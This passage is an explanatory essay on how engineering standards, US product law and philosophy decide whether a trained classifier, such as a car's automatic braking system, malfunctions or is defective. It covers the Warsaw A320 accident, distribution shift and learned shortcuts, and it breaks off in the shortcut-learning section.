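# Malfunction or working as trained: what counts as a defect in a learned system

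## What defect, failure and training mean

A car can hit an obstacle because a brake line bursts, fluid escapes and the pads never grip the discs. A car with automatic braking can also hit an obstacle while every part of it works. The camera delivers a sharp picture and the computer runs the code exactly as the engineers wrote it. But the image classifier, the program that sorts camera pictures into classes such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian", puts an overturned caravan under "background" because the pictures it learned from contained nothing like one. A mechanic who inspects the first car finds the split brake line, but an engineer who inspects the second may find no part to replace.

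Machine learning produces software by having a computer adjust a program to fit examples, instead of having a programmer write the rules. Such software now helps to steer and brake cars, and when it contributes to a crash, regulators, investigators, courts and manufacturers have to describe what went wrong. The classifier in the caravan crash was working as trained, meaning that the released code and model ran intact and training had led the model to produce the harmful output for that input. A malfunction is a departure from the standard a system is supposed to meet, and philosophers disagree about what determines that standard. The classifier did not malfunction by the standard of its code, but it clearly did by the standard of what an automatic brake is for. Car safety engineers use a separate term, functional insufficiency, for a limit of specification or performance that creates a hazard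 although nothing is faulty. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) gives the example of an object detector that detects too few obstacles. "Defect" is a legal term for a property of a product that a given law or body treats as making the product unacceptably unsafe, whether or not a part is broken.

### Fault, error and failure

Dependable-computing engineers have been developing a common vocabulary for breakdowns since 1980. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set out what they regarded as a minimum consensus. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. In the brake line, the fault is the weak spot in the pipe wall, the error is the lost pressure, and the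 failure is that the car doesn't slow down. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input or condition activates it, and an error can be overwritten or masked by a backup before it affects anybody.

The same chain applies to software. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* (Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, 2001) gives the example of a programmer who writes a wrong instruction. The instruction is a fault, which stays dormant until an input causes the computer to execute it. The wrong value that results is an error, and if that value reaches the user, there is a failure. In another example, the person who writes the specification forgets to describe a function. The builders follow the specification, so the system lacks that function and fails when an input calls for it.

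Each of these chains begins with something an investigator can point to, whether a spot in a pipe, a line of code or a gap in a document. Engineers can also count software faults. The 2001 report gives a range of 10 to 300 per thousand lines of code during development, and 0.01 to 10 after developers have searched for faults and removed those they found. Ordinary software is therefore also sold with faults, and its makers know this. But each fault has a location, and once somebody finds it, a programmer can usually correct it there.

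Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against a system's function, meaning what people intend it to do, rather than its written specification. A system can therefore comply with its specification and still fail, in which case the specification has a fault. They accept that, as a result, failures "can be subjective and disputable".

Deciding what to call the fault also takes judgment. The programmer's mistake had a cause, perhaps a deadline, and the deadline had a cause too. In the words of the 2001 report, "Fault is a concept that serves to stop recursion", and people stop in different places. A maintenance engineer might stop at the circuit board, and a semiconductor physicist inside the chip. The failure of a component is also a fault in the larger system that contains it. The missed caravan is a failure of the classifier and a fault in the braking system that relies on its output. A car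 maker that bought the classifier from a supplier can immediately identify the classifier as the fault, but the supplier has to find the fault inside the classifier, which is hard.

### How a model is trained

A simple classifier might only tell whether a picture contains an obstacle. To build one, engineers first collect pictures, called the training data. People then label each picture with the right answer, "obstacle" or "no obstacle". The model is a very long formula. It takes the brightness of every pixel, multiplies and adds these values using millions of adjustable numbers called weights, and produces a score between 0 and 1 that engineers read as the probability of an obstacle. The weights typically start as random numbers, so the first scores are useless.

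To improve the model, the engineers need a training objective, a quantity that training pushes the model to raise or lower. A common choice is a penalty of minus the natural logarithm of the score the model gave to the right answer, averaged over all the pictures. If a picture contains an obstacle and the model scores it at 0.9, the penalty is about 0.11; at 0.1 it is about 2.30. An optimisation algorithm works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the average penalty. It then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty and repeats this many thousands of times, so nobody picks the final values of the weights.

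Because the objective is an average, rare cases have little effect on it. In a set of 10,000 pictures, one badly misjudged picture with a penalty of 5 adds 0.0005 to the average. A kind of obstacle that is absent from the set adds nothing, so the optimisation does not directly correct errors on it. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, point out that even a representative training set may contain few of the situations that matter most for safety, since these are often rare.

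Engineers have to choose the decision threshold, the score above which the car brakes. In an invented example, they test the finished model on 1,000 pictures with obstacles and 1,000 without. With a threshold of 0.5, the model misses 20 obstacles and brakes needlessly 10 times. With 0.3, it misses 8 and brakes needlessly 60 times. Lowering the threshold leaves the weights unchanged but trades missed obstacles for needless braking, which is also dangerous when another car follows close behind. If the engineers choose 0.5 and a car later hits an obstacle that scored 0.4, their choice will look like a fault. Avižienis and colleagues classify such choices as deliberate faults without malice, which generally come from trade-offs and which people often recognise as faults only after the failure.

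People chose the data, the labels, the shape of the formula, the objective and the threshold. Optimisation set the weights, which determine most of the behaviour. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) contrasts neural networks (formulas of the layered kind just described) with ordinary programs, whose logic lies in their control flow, the sequence of steps and branches that a reader can follow. In an ordinary program, a difference between the actual and the expected output indicates a bug, but a wrong classification by a neural network does not necessarily indicate one, since no such network can guarantee complete accuracy. According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), developers design learned components knowing that these components have an error rate and will periodically fail.

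An error rate does not by itself make a system unfit for use. By one definition from Avižienis and colleagues, a system is dependable if it avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. The dispute then shifts from a single error to how often the system makes errors and who decides what is acceptable.

### What stands in for a specification

Salay and Czarnecki ask, "What is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" One can write down some rules, such as that a pedestrian is upright and has two legs, but some pedestrians use wheelchairs or have just fallen over. The evidence they cite suggests that rules only partly capture human categories of this sort and that examples are needed for the rest, which is much of the reason engineers turned to learning. But the examples are not a specification, because a specification covers every possible input, perhaps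 infinitely many, while a training set is finite and is not guaranteed to represent the inputs a car will meet. At best, the trained model is correct for the training set, within the limits of the formula and the learning algorithm.

Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much this limits the checking of software. They took the checking methods recommended in ISO 26262, a car safety standard, and weighted them by how strongly the standard recommends each. If the software is readable but has no specification, about half of the methods still apply. If it has a specification but nobody can read its inner workings, 97 per cent of the testing methods still apply, but only 26 per cent of the verification methods, such as inspections and walkthroughs, do. Neural networks for perception tend to lack both a specification and readable inner workings.

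Missing a pedestrian is still a failure, measured against the classifier's function. The two also remark that a person reviewing a pedestrian classifier could spot bad logic without consulting a document, because everybody is an expert at recognising pedestrians. The fault behind the miss is not obvious to the investigator. It could lie in missing training pictures, the labelling instructions, the objective, the threshold, or the decision to sell the car for use on roads where it might meet an overturned caravan.

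Makers of driving systems do put that last decision in writing. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, for instance on motorways, in daylight, in dry weather and below a certain speed. It gives an investigator something to measure against, although it doesn't specify how to tell a caravan from the background. A system that misses an obstacle inside the domain has fallen short under the conditions it was designed for. If the miss happens outside the domain, the investigator has to ask why the car allowed the driver to switch the system on there, and whether this was foreseeable misuse, meaning use that goes against the instructions but that a manufacturer should expect from ordinary people.

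Learned systems have ordinary faults too. A program may swap the red and blue channels of every picture, or load last year's weights. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) classifies real faults in these systems, drawing in part on interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners. For 13 of the 15 categories, at least half of the 21 other developers surveyed reported having met such a fault. So an investigator has to rule out ordinary bugs before concluding that a system containing a neural network was working as trained.

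### The three kinds of defect in product law

Engineers often use "defect" for any fault, including one that has never hurt anybody. American product law uses the word more narrowly. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a statement of the law by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, distinguishes three kinds of defect. CALI's online casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reprints the 1998 definitions. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. It has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and the lack of that alternative makes it not reasonably safe. It has a warning defect when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced those risks and the lack of them makes it not reasonably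 safe.

A brake line with a thinner wall than the drawings specify has a manufacturing defect. If the drawings run the line against a hot exhaust pipe, the complaint is about design. The caravan crash fits the manufacturing category badly, because every car of the model carries the same weights, and each copy is what the maker meant to ship unless a file was damaged on the way. The "intended design" is the plan for building the product. If it meant the product's purpose, the classifier's failure to recognize caravans would count as a manufacturing defect, but so would almost any bad design. To keep the two categories separate, the Supreme Court of Texas held in 2007, in a decision that CALI reprints, that a manufacturing defect requires a deviation from specifications or planned output. When a model works as trained, the argument will mostly be about its design, including the training data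 and the threshold, and about what the maker told drivers.

### Who makes the finding

In the United States, the vehicle regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, asks whether a vehicle has a safety defect. The U.S. Code defines "defect" circularly but broadly, as including any defect in "performance, construction, a component, or material". Congress listed performance separately from components, so a vehicle could be defective without having a broken part. The same section defines motor vehicle safety as performance that protects the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents arising from design, construction or performance.

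The National Transportation Safety Board (2022) investigates accidents to determine their probable causes and recommend ways to prevent future ones. Under its rules, it does not investigate to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. It can name several causes for one accident, including causes that no law treats as defects.

A court in a product case decides who pays. Under the Restatement, a commercial seller is liable for harm caused by a defect, so the injured person must prove both the defect and that it caused the injury. Under the U.S. Code, a maker can be liable at common law even if it complies with a federal vehicle safety standard.

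Under *49 USC 30120*, a manufacturer that is required to give notice of a defect must remedy it free of charge, and may choose between repairing the vehicle, replacing it and refunding the price. A repair is not adequate if it substantially impairs the vehicle's operation. For a learned system, the developer has to work out what to fix, and the repair might be a lower threshold, a smaller operational design domain, or new weights from a larger training set.

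These bodies can reach different conclusions about the same crash without contradicting each other. In the caravan case, the regulator might find an unreasonable risk in the whole fleet, while the board names the classifier's limits and an inattentive driver as probable causes. A court might still reject the injured person's claim for lack of proof that a reasonable alternative design existed. Meanwhile, the developer adds ten thousand pictures of overturned vehicles and retrains the model. If the new model brakes for caravans, the missing pictures were a cause of the old one's failure, but this doesn't establish whether their absence had made the car unreasonably dangerous.

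## When a trained system can be said to malfunction

Whether the classifier that missed the overturned caravan malfunctioned depends on the standard used to judge it. An investigator can compare it with the code and weights the maker released, the training objective, the designers' intentions, or the safety users may expect. These standards lead to different conclusions about the same crash.

### Four standards for one crash

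Suppose the car recorded the picture its camera took just before the impact. An engineer can check the car against the released code and weights by loading a fresh copy onto a working computer and feeding it the picture. The classifier in the car scored the caravan at 0.04 for "obstacle", and the fresh copy gives the same score, so by this standard nothing malfunctioned. The same would be true of any output, however absurd, as long as every intact copy produced it.

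The training objective is a less clear standard. Suppose training brought the average penalty down to 0.05, as low as the engineers had hoped, so that the model is a success by that measure. A person would label the caravan picture "obstacle", and the penalty for the model's score of 0.04 on that picture is about 3.2, some 64 times the average. The output is therefore an error by the same formula used to judge the model a success. The model still meets its objective, because the objective sets a target for the average penalty and no limit for any single picture.

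The designers wanted the car to brake for large objects in its lane, and a caravan is a large object, so by their intention the brake malfunctioned when it missed the caravan. They may answer that they knew the classifier would miss some objects and that they intended a brake that works most of the time. The car safety standard ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) supports them, because it defines intended behaviour as what the developer considers nominal, given the inherent limits of the components and technology. If missing unusual objects is one of those limits, the miss was intended behaviour. Whether the brake malfunctioned therefore depends on whether "intention" means the designers' goal or the performance they accepted.

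Users don't know about average penalties, so what they can fairly expect depends on the name of the function, the advertising, the manual and what other cars do. A driver who paid for automatic emergency braking can fairly expect it to detect a caravan lying across a motorway at noon, and by that standard the system malfunctioned. If the manual and the dashboard had both warned that the system ignores stationary objects above 80 km/h, the expectation would be weaker. ISO accepts that the behaviour a developer specifies might not match what the driver expects.

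A car can also malfunction by the standard of the release and still do what its designers and driver want. Suppose a memory error altered a few weights in one car, and the altered classifier happened to score the caravan at 0.7. That car brakes and nobody is hurt. The other cars in the fleet meet the standard of the release but don't do what their designers and drivers want. A manufacturer that says a system "performed as designed" may therefore be right by one standard and wrong by another.

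### The argument that software cannot malfunction

Some philosophers hold that software cannot malfunction in the way hardware does. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) distinguishes a type, such as a model of starter motor, from a token, such as the motor in one particular car. A token "dysfunctions" if it is less reliable or less effective than one can justifiably expect for its type. A starter motor with a few missing teeth usually starts the car but fails whenever the gap lines up with the flywheel, so it dysfunctions. A cheap dart gun that often misses does not dysfunction if it hits as often as others of its type. If a whole model of ballpoint writes badly, the model is badly designed, but each pen works as well as one can expect for its type.

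For software, the argument then runs like this:

1. A token dysfunctions only if it performs worse than one can justifiably expect of its type.
2. All copies of a program carry out the same design, which fixes what each copy does.
3. If one copy still performs worse than another, the cause lies outside the program. It may be hardware, such as a scratched disc or an overheated processor, or other software, such as a faulty compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions).
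4. So no copy of a program can dysfunction.

Products can also go wrong while doing their job. Floridi and colleagues use "misfunction" for an avoidable harmful side effect of normal use, as when a film camera takes good pictures but overheats and may burn the photographer. A single token misfunctions only if normal tokens of its type lack the side effect, and by premise 2 a program has no such normal copies to compare with a bad one. In 2008 a patch for the online game *EVE Online* used the same file name as an operating system start-up file, and several thousand computers would not start. Every copy of the patch contained the same mistake, so on this account the engineers had designed the patch badly, but no copy misfunctioned.

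A whole type of software can misfunction, but only in comparison with another type. If one word processor restarted whenever a user switched from English to Hebrew and indented the text, and a comparable word processor did not, the first type would misfunction. Floridi and colleagues accept even this only in a "loose sense", because the problem always results from a design error.

The caravan crash fits the argument for copies. Every car of the model would have failed to detect the caravan, so no car's classifier was worse than the rest, and any error lies with the people who designed it. But the account treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake differently. Needless braking is a harmful side effect, so a classifier type that brakes for road signs can misfunction if a comparable type does not. Failing to detect an obstacle is a failure to do the classifier's job, which the definitions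 treat as bad design. Yet engineers can make one mistake rarer and the other more common by adjusting a single threshold.

The word "avoidable" also makes the verdict depend on what technology is available. For Floridi and colleagues, a side effect is avoidable if alternatives of comparable use are available without extraordinary effort. Petrol cars pollute, but for a long time all comparable cars ran on petrol, so people regretted the fumes but considered the cars sound. As clean cars become available at comparable cost, the same fumes may come to count as misfunction. A classifier that brakes for road signs could likewise change status when a competitor releases a better one, even though its weights have not changed. The test resembles the "reasonable alternative design" test in American product liability law.

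### Where the argument is weak

Floridi and colleagues give the example of a programmer who means to write a program that multiplies two numbers but accidentally writes one that adds them. They hold that, strictly, one should judge the copies against addition, and that as adding programs they work perfectly. But every program computes what it computes, so no program could fail by this standard, and premise 2 has settled the question before anyone looks at a particular program. The conclusion is about whether to blame the copy or the design, and it gives no reason to think that the product is sound.

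Their own definitions still let one call the car's classifier dysfunctional compared with obstacle detectors in general. The definitions make every verdict relative to a "level of abstraction", roughly the level of detail at which one describes the thing, and they allow a type to be a token of some wider type. For example, a camera model that never takes a picture is not dysfunctional compared with itself, but one may call it dysfunctional compared with cameras in general.

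In a direct reply, *Can't Software Malfunction?*, de Haas and Houkes (2025) dispute the idea that design fixes behaviour. They argue that the claim rests on untenable assumptions about software and the people who make it. They deny that software is self-contained and that it fixes the behaviour of the machines that run it. Modern software and computers are too complex for that, they argue, so performance may vary "without either hardware failures or design errors".

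Two working processors can run the same neural network on the same input and get slightly different scores, because computers round their sums and the processors may add the network's millions of products in different orders. With three significant digits, for example, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. The difference hardly ever matters, but if cars brake at a score of 0.5, a car whose processor gets 0.50001 will brake and one whose processor gets 0.49999 will not, even though neither processor is broken. Calling it a design error to tolerate this variation would stretch the term to cover nearly everything that can happen inside a computer.

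Training also makes it harder to say what the type is. Suppose engineers run the same training recipe ten times, with the same pictures and objective but different random starting weights. Nine of the resulting models miss about 20 obstacles in 1,000, and one misses 60. If the recipe is the type, the model that misses 60 is a token that performs worse than one can justifiably expect, like the starter motor with missing teeth. If the maker then copies that model into 100,000 cars, comparing the cars with one another won't reveal the dysfunction, even though copying did not change the model.

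### Intention, selection and use

The argument about copies leaves open what gives a product its function. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists the main accounts, which derive an artefact's function from its designers' intentions, its users' practices and goals, its causal role in a larger system, or its history. The intention account is close to common sense. *Functions From Regulation* (2004) uses the example of a loaded stapler that will not staple. It malfunctions because somebody designed it to staple paper. On this account, every copy of the adding program also malfunctions, because its author meant it to multiply.

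Designers' intentions explain what a classifier as a whole is for better than what its parts are for, because no engineer decided what any particular weight should do. Some philosophers therefore look to history, as biologists do with organs. On the selected-effects theory, a heart has the function of pumping because natural selection preserved hearts for their pumping, and a heart that cannot pump malfunctions even though nobody designed it. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, extends this to training, which preserves the combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies the others. One of his examples is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. Pictures of pandas set off a characteristic pattern of activity in the network, and training preserved the weights through which that pattern leads to the answer "panda".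 If training thereby gave the pattern the function of indicating pandas, the pattern malfunctions when a picture of a football sets it off.

Training differs from natural selection because it repeatedly adjusts a single system that has no offspring, whereas natural selection works on populations in which organisms with useful traits leave more offspring. Also, the fact that something persists because of its effects is not enough to give it a function. Butlin cites the philosopher Christopher Boorse's example of a leaking gas hose, where the leak persists because the gas poisons anybody who comes to repair it. Hardly anyone would say that poisoning repairmen is the leak's function. Following Nicholas Shea, Butlin answers that learning from feedback and natural selection, unlike the leak, both build up complex adaptations and enable systems to bring about outcomes robustly. He adds that learning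 procedures themselves have functions, because evolution or engineers produced them.

These seem good reasons for treating training as a kind of selection, but it is much less clear that doing so helps anyone who has to judge a crash. Suppose every vehicle in the training pictures was upright. We could then say that training selected the classifier's weights for responding to vehicles, or for responding to upright vehicles, because no picture separated the two. Missing the caravan was a malfunction on the first description but not on the second. Learned shortcuts make the problem worse. If responding to the dark strip of shadow under each vehicle was enough to lower the penalty, a part of the network that responds only to shadows does what training preserved it for.

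*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes to base functions on present use rather than on history, which is the source of etiological functions. An AI system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it to do something. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function, even if it was trained only to predict the next word. The function of a part is whatever it does that contributes to the function of the whole system. This is meant to answer an objection by the philosopher Hurshman, that engineers cannot give functions to parts whose workings they know nothing about. The Romans, for example, did not know that minerals in their concrete formed tiny plates that resist fracture in seawater. But they wanted concrete that lasts in the sea, and on this view that was enough to give the minerals the function of forming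 those plates.

This idea is more useful for accidents, since a braking system's purpose on the road matters more than the statistics of the images it was trained on. Its weakness is the word "use". If a driver treats a lane-keeping aid as a chauffeur and falls asleep, the driver is using it to drive the car, and by the bare definition the aid malfunctions when it fails to do so. Floridi and colleagues exclude such cases by limiting dysfunction to uses that the designer intended or that common usage accepts. A telephone that holds a door open badly is not a dysfunctional doorstop. But if thousands of drivers use the aid as a chauffeur and the maker should have expected it, the case is not as simple as the telephone's.

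### Malfunctions in the narrow sense

By the narrowest standard, a learned system malfunctions when what runs in the car differs from what the engineers built and tested. This can happen in several ways, which leave different traces.

Weights can become corrupted in storage. Computers commonly store each weight as 32 bits. Changing one particular bit of the weight 0.5 turns it into about 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup>, large enough to outweigh everything else in the sum. Changing the least significant bit alters the weight by about 0.00000006, which will almost never affect the result. Engineers detect corruption by comparing the file's checksum, a short number computed from its entire contents, with that of the released version.

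Hardware errors may change the score while leaving the file intact. For example, a worn or overheated processor may occasionally multiply wrongly even though the file's checksum matches. Running the recorded picture on another processor will usually reveal the difference, although an occasional error can be hard to reproduce.

In a preprocessing mismatch, the car prepares pictures differently from the way the engineers prepared them for training. The training program may have divided every brightness value by 255 to give values from 0 to 1, while the car's program leaves them at 0 to 255. The weights and processor are sound, but the model receives numbers outside the range used in training. Replaying the picture on a fresh copy of the car's software won't reveal this, because the fresh copy makes the same mistake. The investigator has to send the picture through the program the engineers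 used in training and compare the scores. Floridi and colleagues would call the mismatch a design error because it is in every copy, but it is a malfunction when measured against the engineers' own plan for the system. Developers of language models have traced bad answers to comparable bugs in the systems that run their models.

If the checksum matches, a second processor produces the same output and the training program gives the same score, only the model itself remains to be examined. It is working as trained, but something may still have gone wrong during training.

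### A bug that produces an intact but bad model

Suppose a maker planned to train a model on 500,000 pictures, including 4,000 of overturned vehicles. A bug in the program that loads the pictures makes it skip every file with a space in its name. All 4,000 files have spaces in their names because they came from one supplier. Training finishes without an error message, and the maker releases a model that was trained on no pictures of overturned vehicles.

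The model has no defect and is working as trained if we judge it by the released code and weights. If we judge it by the training objective, the answer depends on which pictures we include in the average, because the penalty is low on the 496,000 that the program loaded and may be high on the 4,000 it skipped. The brake malfunctioned if we judge it by what its designers intended or what users may expect.

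The nearest precedent is a faulty compiler. If a programmer writes correct source code and the compiler mistranslates it, Floridi and colleagues attribute the malfunction to the compiler. A training program similarly turns pictures, labels and an objective into weights. By that analogy, the fault is in the training program and the model is its faulty product, just as a part from a miscut mould is faulty even if it matches every other part from that mould.

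The case is harder if a second maker never thought of overturned vehicles and trained on the same 496,000 pictures from the start. With the same random starting weights and the same order of pictures, the two makers could release identical files, and their cars would miss the same caravans with the same scores. Only the first maker's model departs from its maker's plan, so by the standard of the plan only that model malfunctioned. Nobody could discover this by inspecting the cars, and a driver has no reason to care about it. It matters to the engineers because the first maker has to correct a line of code and retrain, while the second has to ask what other objects it failed to think of.

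Retraining also tests whether the bug caused the miss, but one run proves little because a model trained from different random weights may detect the caravan by luck. The engineers should train several models with the bug and several without it and compare how often each group misses overturned vehicles.

### How car safety engineers name hazards without faults

Car engineers address part of this problem with separate standards. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by "malfunctioning behaviour" of electrical and electronic systems. It applies to faults, such as a cracked solder joint or a wrong line of code, that make a system deviate from its intended function, which is presumed safe.

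ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that come from functional insufficiencies, which can be in a system's specification or its performance. The standard has been due for revision since October 2025. A cruise control specification is insufficient if it leaves the following distance incomplete, so that the car drives too close to the one in front. A sensor with too short a range is insufficient in performance. Neither insufficiency does harm until a "triggering condition" on the road activates it. In one of ISO's examples, an automatic emergency brake misidentifies a road sign on a motorway as a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The circumstances that led to the error are the triggering condition, and the inaccurate perception is the insufficiency.

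Sometimes a crash requires several insufficiencies at once. ISO describes a motorway assistant with a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. For harm to occur, one condition must cause the system to steer a wrong course, the driver must be inattentive, and another condition must cause the camera to miss the inattention. An investigator who looked only for faults would find none in the steering or the camera.

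The boundary between the standards is partly conventional. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies can be seen as systematic faults, meaning faults built into a design, but it separates the two because their remedies differ. Engineers remove a fault by restoring the intended function, but they may have to deal with an insufficiency by changing the function, restricting where it operates, or handing control back to the driver. The preprocessing mismatch therefore belongs under ISO 26262, and the missing caravan pictures under ISO 21448. The loading bug concerns both standards because it is a fault in a development tool that leaves an insufficiency in the car.

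ISO 21448 also sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know of them and whether they are hazardous. Known safe scenarios need no further work. For known hazardous ones, the developers must change the system or show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Unknown hazardous scenarios are the hardest to deal with, because the developers have to search for them, for instance by driving test cars over long distances. Unknown safe scenarios do no harm. The overturned caravan was an unknown hazardous scenario for the system's maker before the crash and a known one afterwards. If the maker retrains the classifier successfully, the scenario will become known and safe.

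Developers can use test driving to put an upper limit on how often cars meet unknown hazardous scenarios, even though nobody can count the scenarios that remain. If test cars cover *n* kilometres without a hazardous event, and such events occur independently at a constant rate, the developers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a claim of less than one event per 100 million kilometres, they need about 300 million kilometres without one. Strictly, the count starts again when they retrain the model, because the new version may fail where the old one succeeded.

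ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies both approaches to AI in road vehicles. It covers random hardware errors, systematic errors and insufficient outputs of the AI components, so its scope includes both a corrupted weight and an unrecognised caravan. It also covers safety topics that there was little reason to include in older standards, such as how developers specify, collect and check their data, how far they can trust the tools that train the model, and how they monitor the model after release. An engineer following it would have had reason to check how many pictures the loading program delivered.

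### The Warsaw landing and safety as control

Even before machine learning, a system could be hazardous without having a fault. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt landed in Warsaw in a thunderstorm. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) describes the events, as does an *Appendix* of extracts from it. The tower had warned the crew of windshear, a sudden change of wind, so they approached faster than usual, as the flight manual instructed. The aircraft touched the runway very lightly.

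The aircraft braked partly with spoilers, wing panels that destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway, and with thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Both are dangerous in the air, so the designers had the computer block them until sensors registered a landing. After the light touchdown, the left landing gear leg did not compress far enough to register as a landing. The spoilers and reversers came on about nine seconds late. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and over an earth bank, and two people died.

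The computer had followed its rule, and the rule had kept the spoilers shut in flight, as the designers intended. But they had also intended the aircraft to stop on the runway, and by that standard the braking system failed. The crew manual's description of the system also had problems. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, the computer scientist Ladkin translated it into a formal notation, which helped him identify ambiguities and gaps.

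The Polish commission put the crew's decisions first among the causes. In the cause statement reproduced in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-211 D-AIPN, Tuesday 14 September 1993*, it added that design features of the aircraft had limited the use of the available brakes, and that the operations manual contained too little information about the increase in landing distance. The commission could therefore criticise the design without finding a broken part.

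Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, built a general account of accidents, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), around cases of this sort. She sets it out in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), which ISO 21448 lists in its bibliography. Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. An accident happens when the controls on a system fail to keep it within safe limits, whether or not any component has failed. Every controller, human or machine, acts on a "process model", a representation of the state of the thing it controls, which feedback keeps up to date. A controller can then create a hazard by failing to give a needed command, giving one that is wrong for the situation, giving one too early or too late, or stopping one too soon or continuing it too long.

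In Warsaw, the computer's process model still represented the aircraft as airborne after the wheels had touched the ground, and the command to brake came too late. In the caravan crash, the process model represented the lane as empty, and the command never came. STAMP would also lead an investigator to the people who control the system less directly, including the engineers who chose the landing rule or the training pictures and the managers who approved the release. Such an analysis tends to find many inadequate controls, but it has no rule for deciding which of them, if any, makes the product defective.

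## Unfamiliar inputs and learned shortcuts

After the caravan crash, the car's maker would probably say that overturned caravans were "outside the training data". That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the classifier missed this one. The training pictures may have contained nothing similar, or the classifier may have relied on a cue that was missing, such as the dark strip of shadow under a vehicle. More pictures of overturned vehicles might fix the first problem, but a classifier that relies on shadows could still miss an upright lorry on an overcast day.

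### How a change in inputs changes the error rate

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs or relations in a model's training data and those it meets in use. To describe it, let *x* be an input, such as a picture, and *y* its right label. The training data come from a joint distribution *p*(*x*, *y*), which gives the probability of each combination of picture and label. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) splits it in two ways:

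*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*y*|*x*) *p*(*x*) = *p*(*x*|*y*) *p*(*y*)

Here *p*(*y*|*x*) is the probability of a label for a given picture, and *p*(*x*|*y*) is the probability of a picture among all those with a given label. If *q* is the distribution in use, the name of the shift depends on which part changes:

- In covariate shift, *q*(*x*) ≠ *p*(*x*) while *q*(*y*|*x*) = *p*(*y*|*x*). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that engineers train on daytime pictures and deploy at night.
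- In label shift, *q*(*y*) ≠ *p*(*y*) while *q*(*x*|*y*) = *p*(*x*|*y*). During an epidemic more patients have the disease, although it looks the same in each of them.
- In concept drift, *q*(*y*|*x*) ≠ *p*(*y*|*x*) while *q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*). In an example from *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), doctors who once labelled certain cloudy patches on a chest X-ray as bacterial pneumonia might label them as COVID-19 pneumonia after 2020.

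Real changes rarely fit one definition exactly. An epidemic, for example, also changes the overall mix of X-rays. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) describes the difference between covariate and label shift as subtle. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, can still make unacceptable errors under distribution shift, according to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026).

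A model's expected error is an average over the inputs it meets:

expected error = Σ *q*(*x*) *e*(*x*)

The sum runs over all possible inputs, and *e*(*x*) is the probability that the model gets input *x* wrong. Before release, engineers estimate the same sum with *p*(*x*) in place of *q*(*x*). Covariate shift changes only the weights in the sum, whereas concept drift changes *e*(*x*) because the right answers have changed.

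Suppose a model errs on 1 per cent of common inputs and 40 per cent of a rare kind, and the rare kind makes up 1 per cent of the test data. The total error is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 40% = 1.39%. If the rare kind rises to 20 per cent of inputs when the model is in use, the total becomes 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 40% = 8.8%. The model and its error rate on each kind of input are unchanged, but someone who saw only the totals would conclude that it had become about six times worse.

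Engineers can calculate an upper limit on such a rise if they know how large the shift is. If the labels keep their meaning, the error cannot rise by more than the largest change in the probability of any group of inputs. In the example that is 19 percentage points, so the error in use could be at most 20.39 per cent. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) looks for more general bounds that also cover inputs that can have more than one right label. Before release, however, engineers can only forecast *q*, so the bound may be wrong if the forecast is.

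The average error rate can also hide a shift in the inputs. A pneumonia detector might flag 90 per cent of X-rays with pneumonia and 10 per cent of those without. In a hospital where 30 per cent of the X-rays show pneumonia, 79 per cent of the flags are right. In a clinic where 1 per cent do, only 8 per cent are right. The error rate is 10 per cent in both places, but a doctor in the clinic will soon learn to ignore the flags.

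### Learned shortcuts

A learned shortcut is a cue that predicted the right answer in the training data but is not what makes the answer right. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network on a toy problem, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers put the shapes elsewhere, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions.

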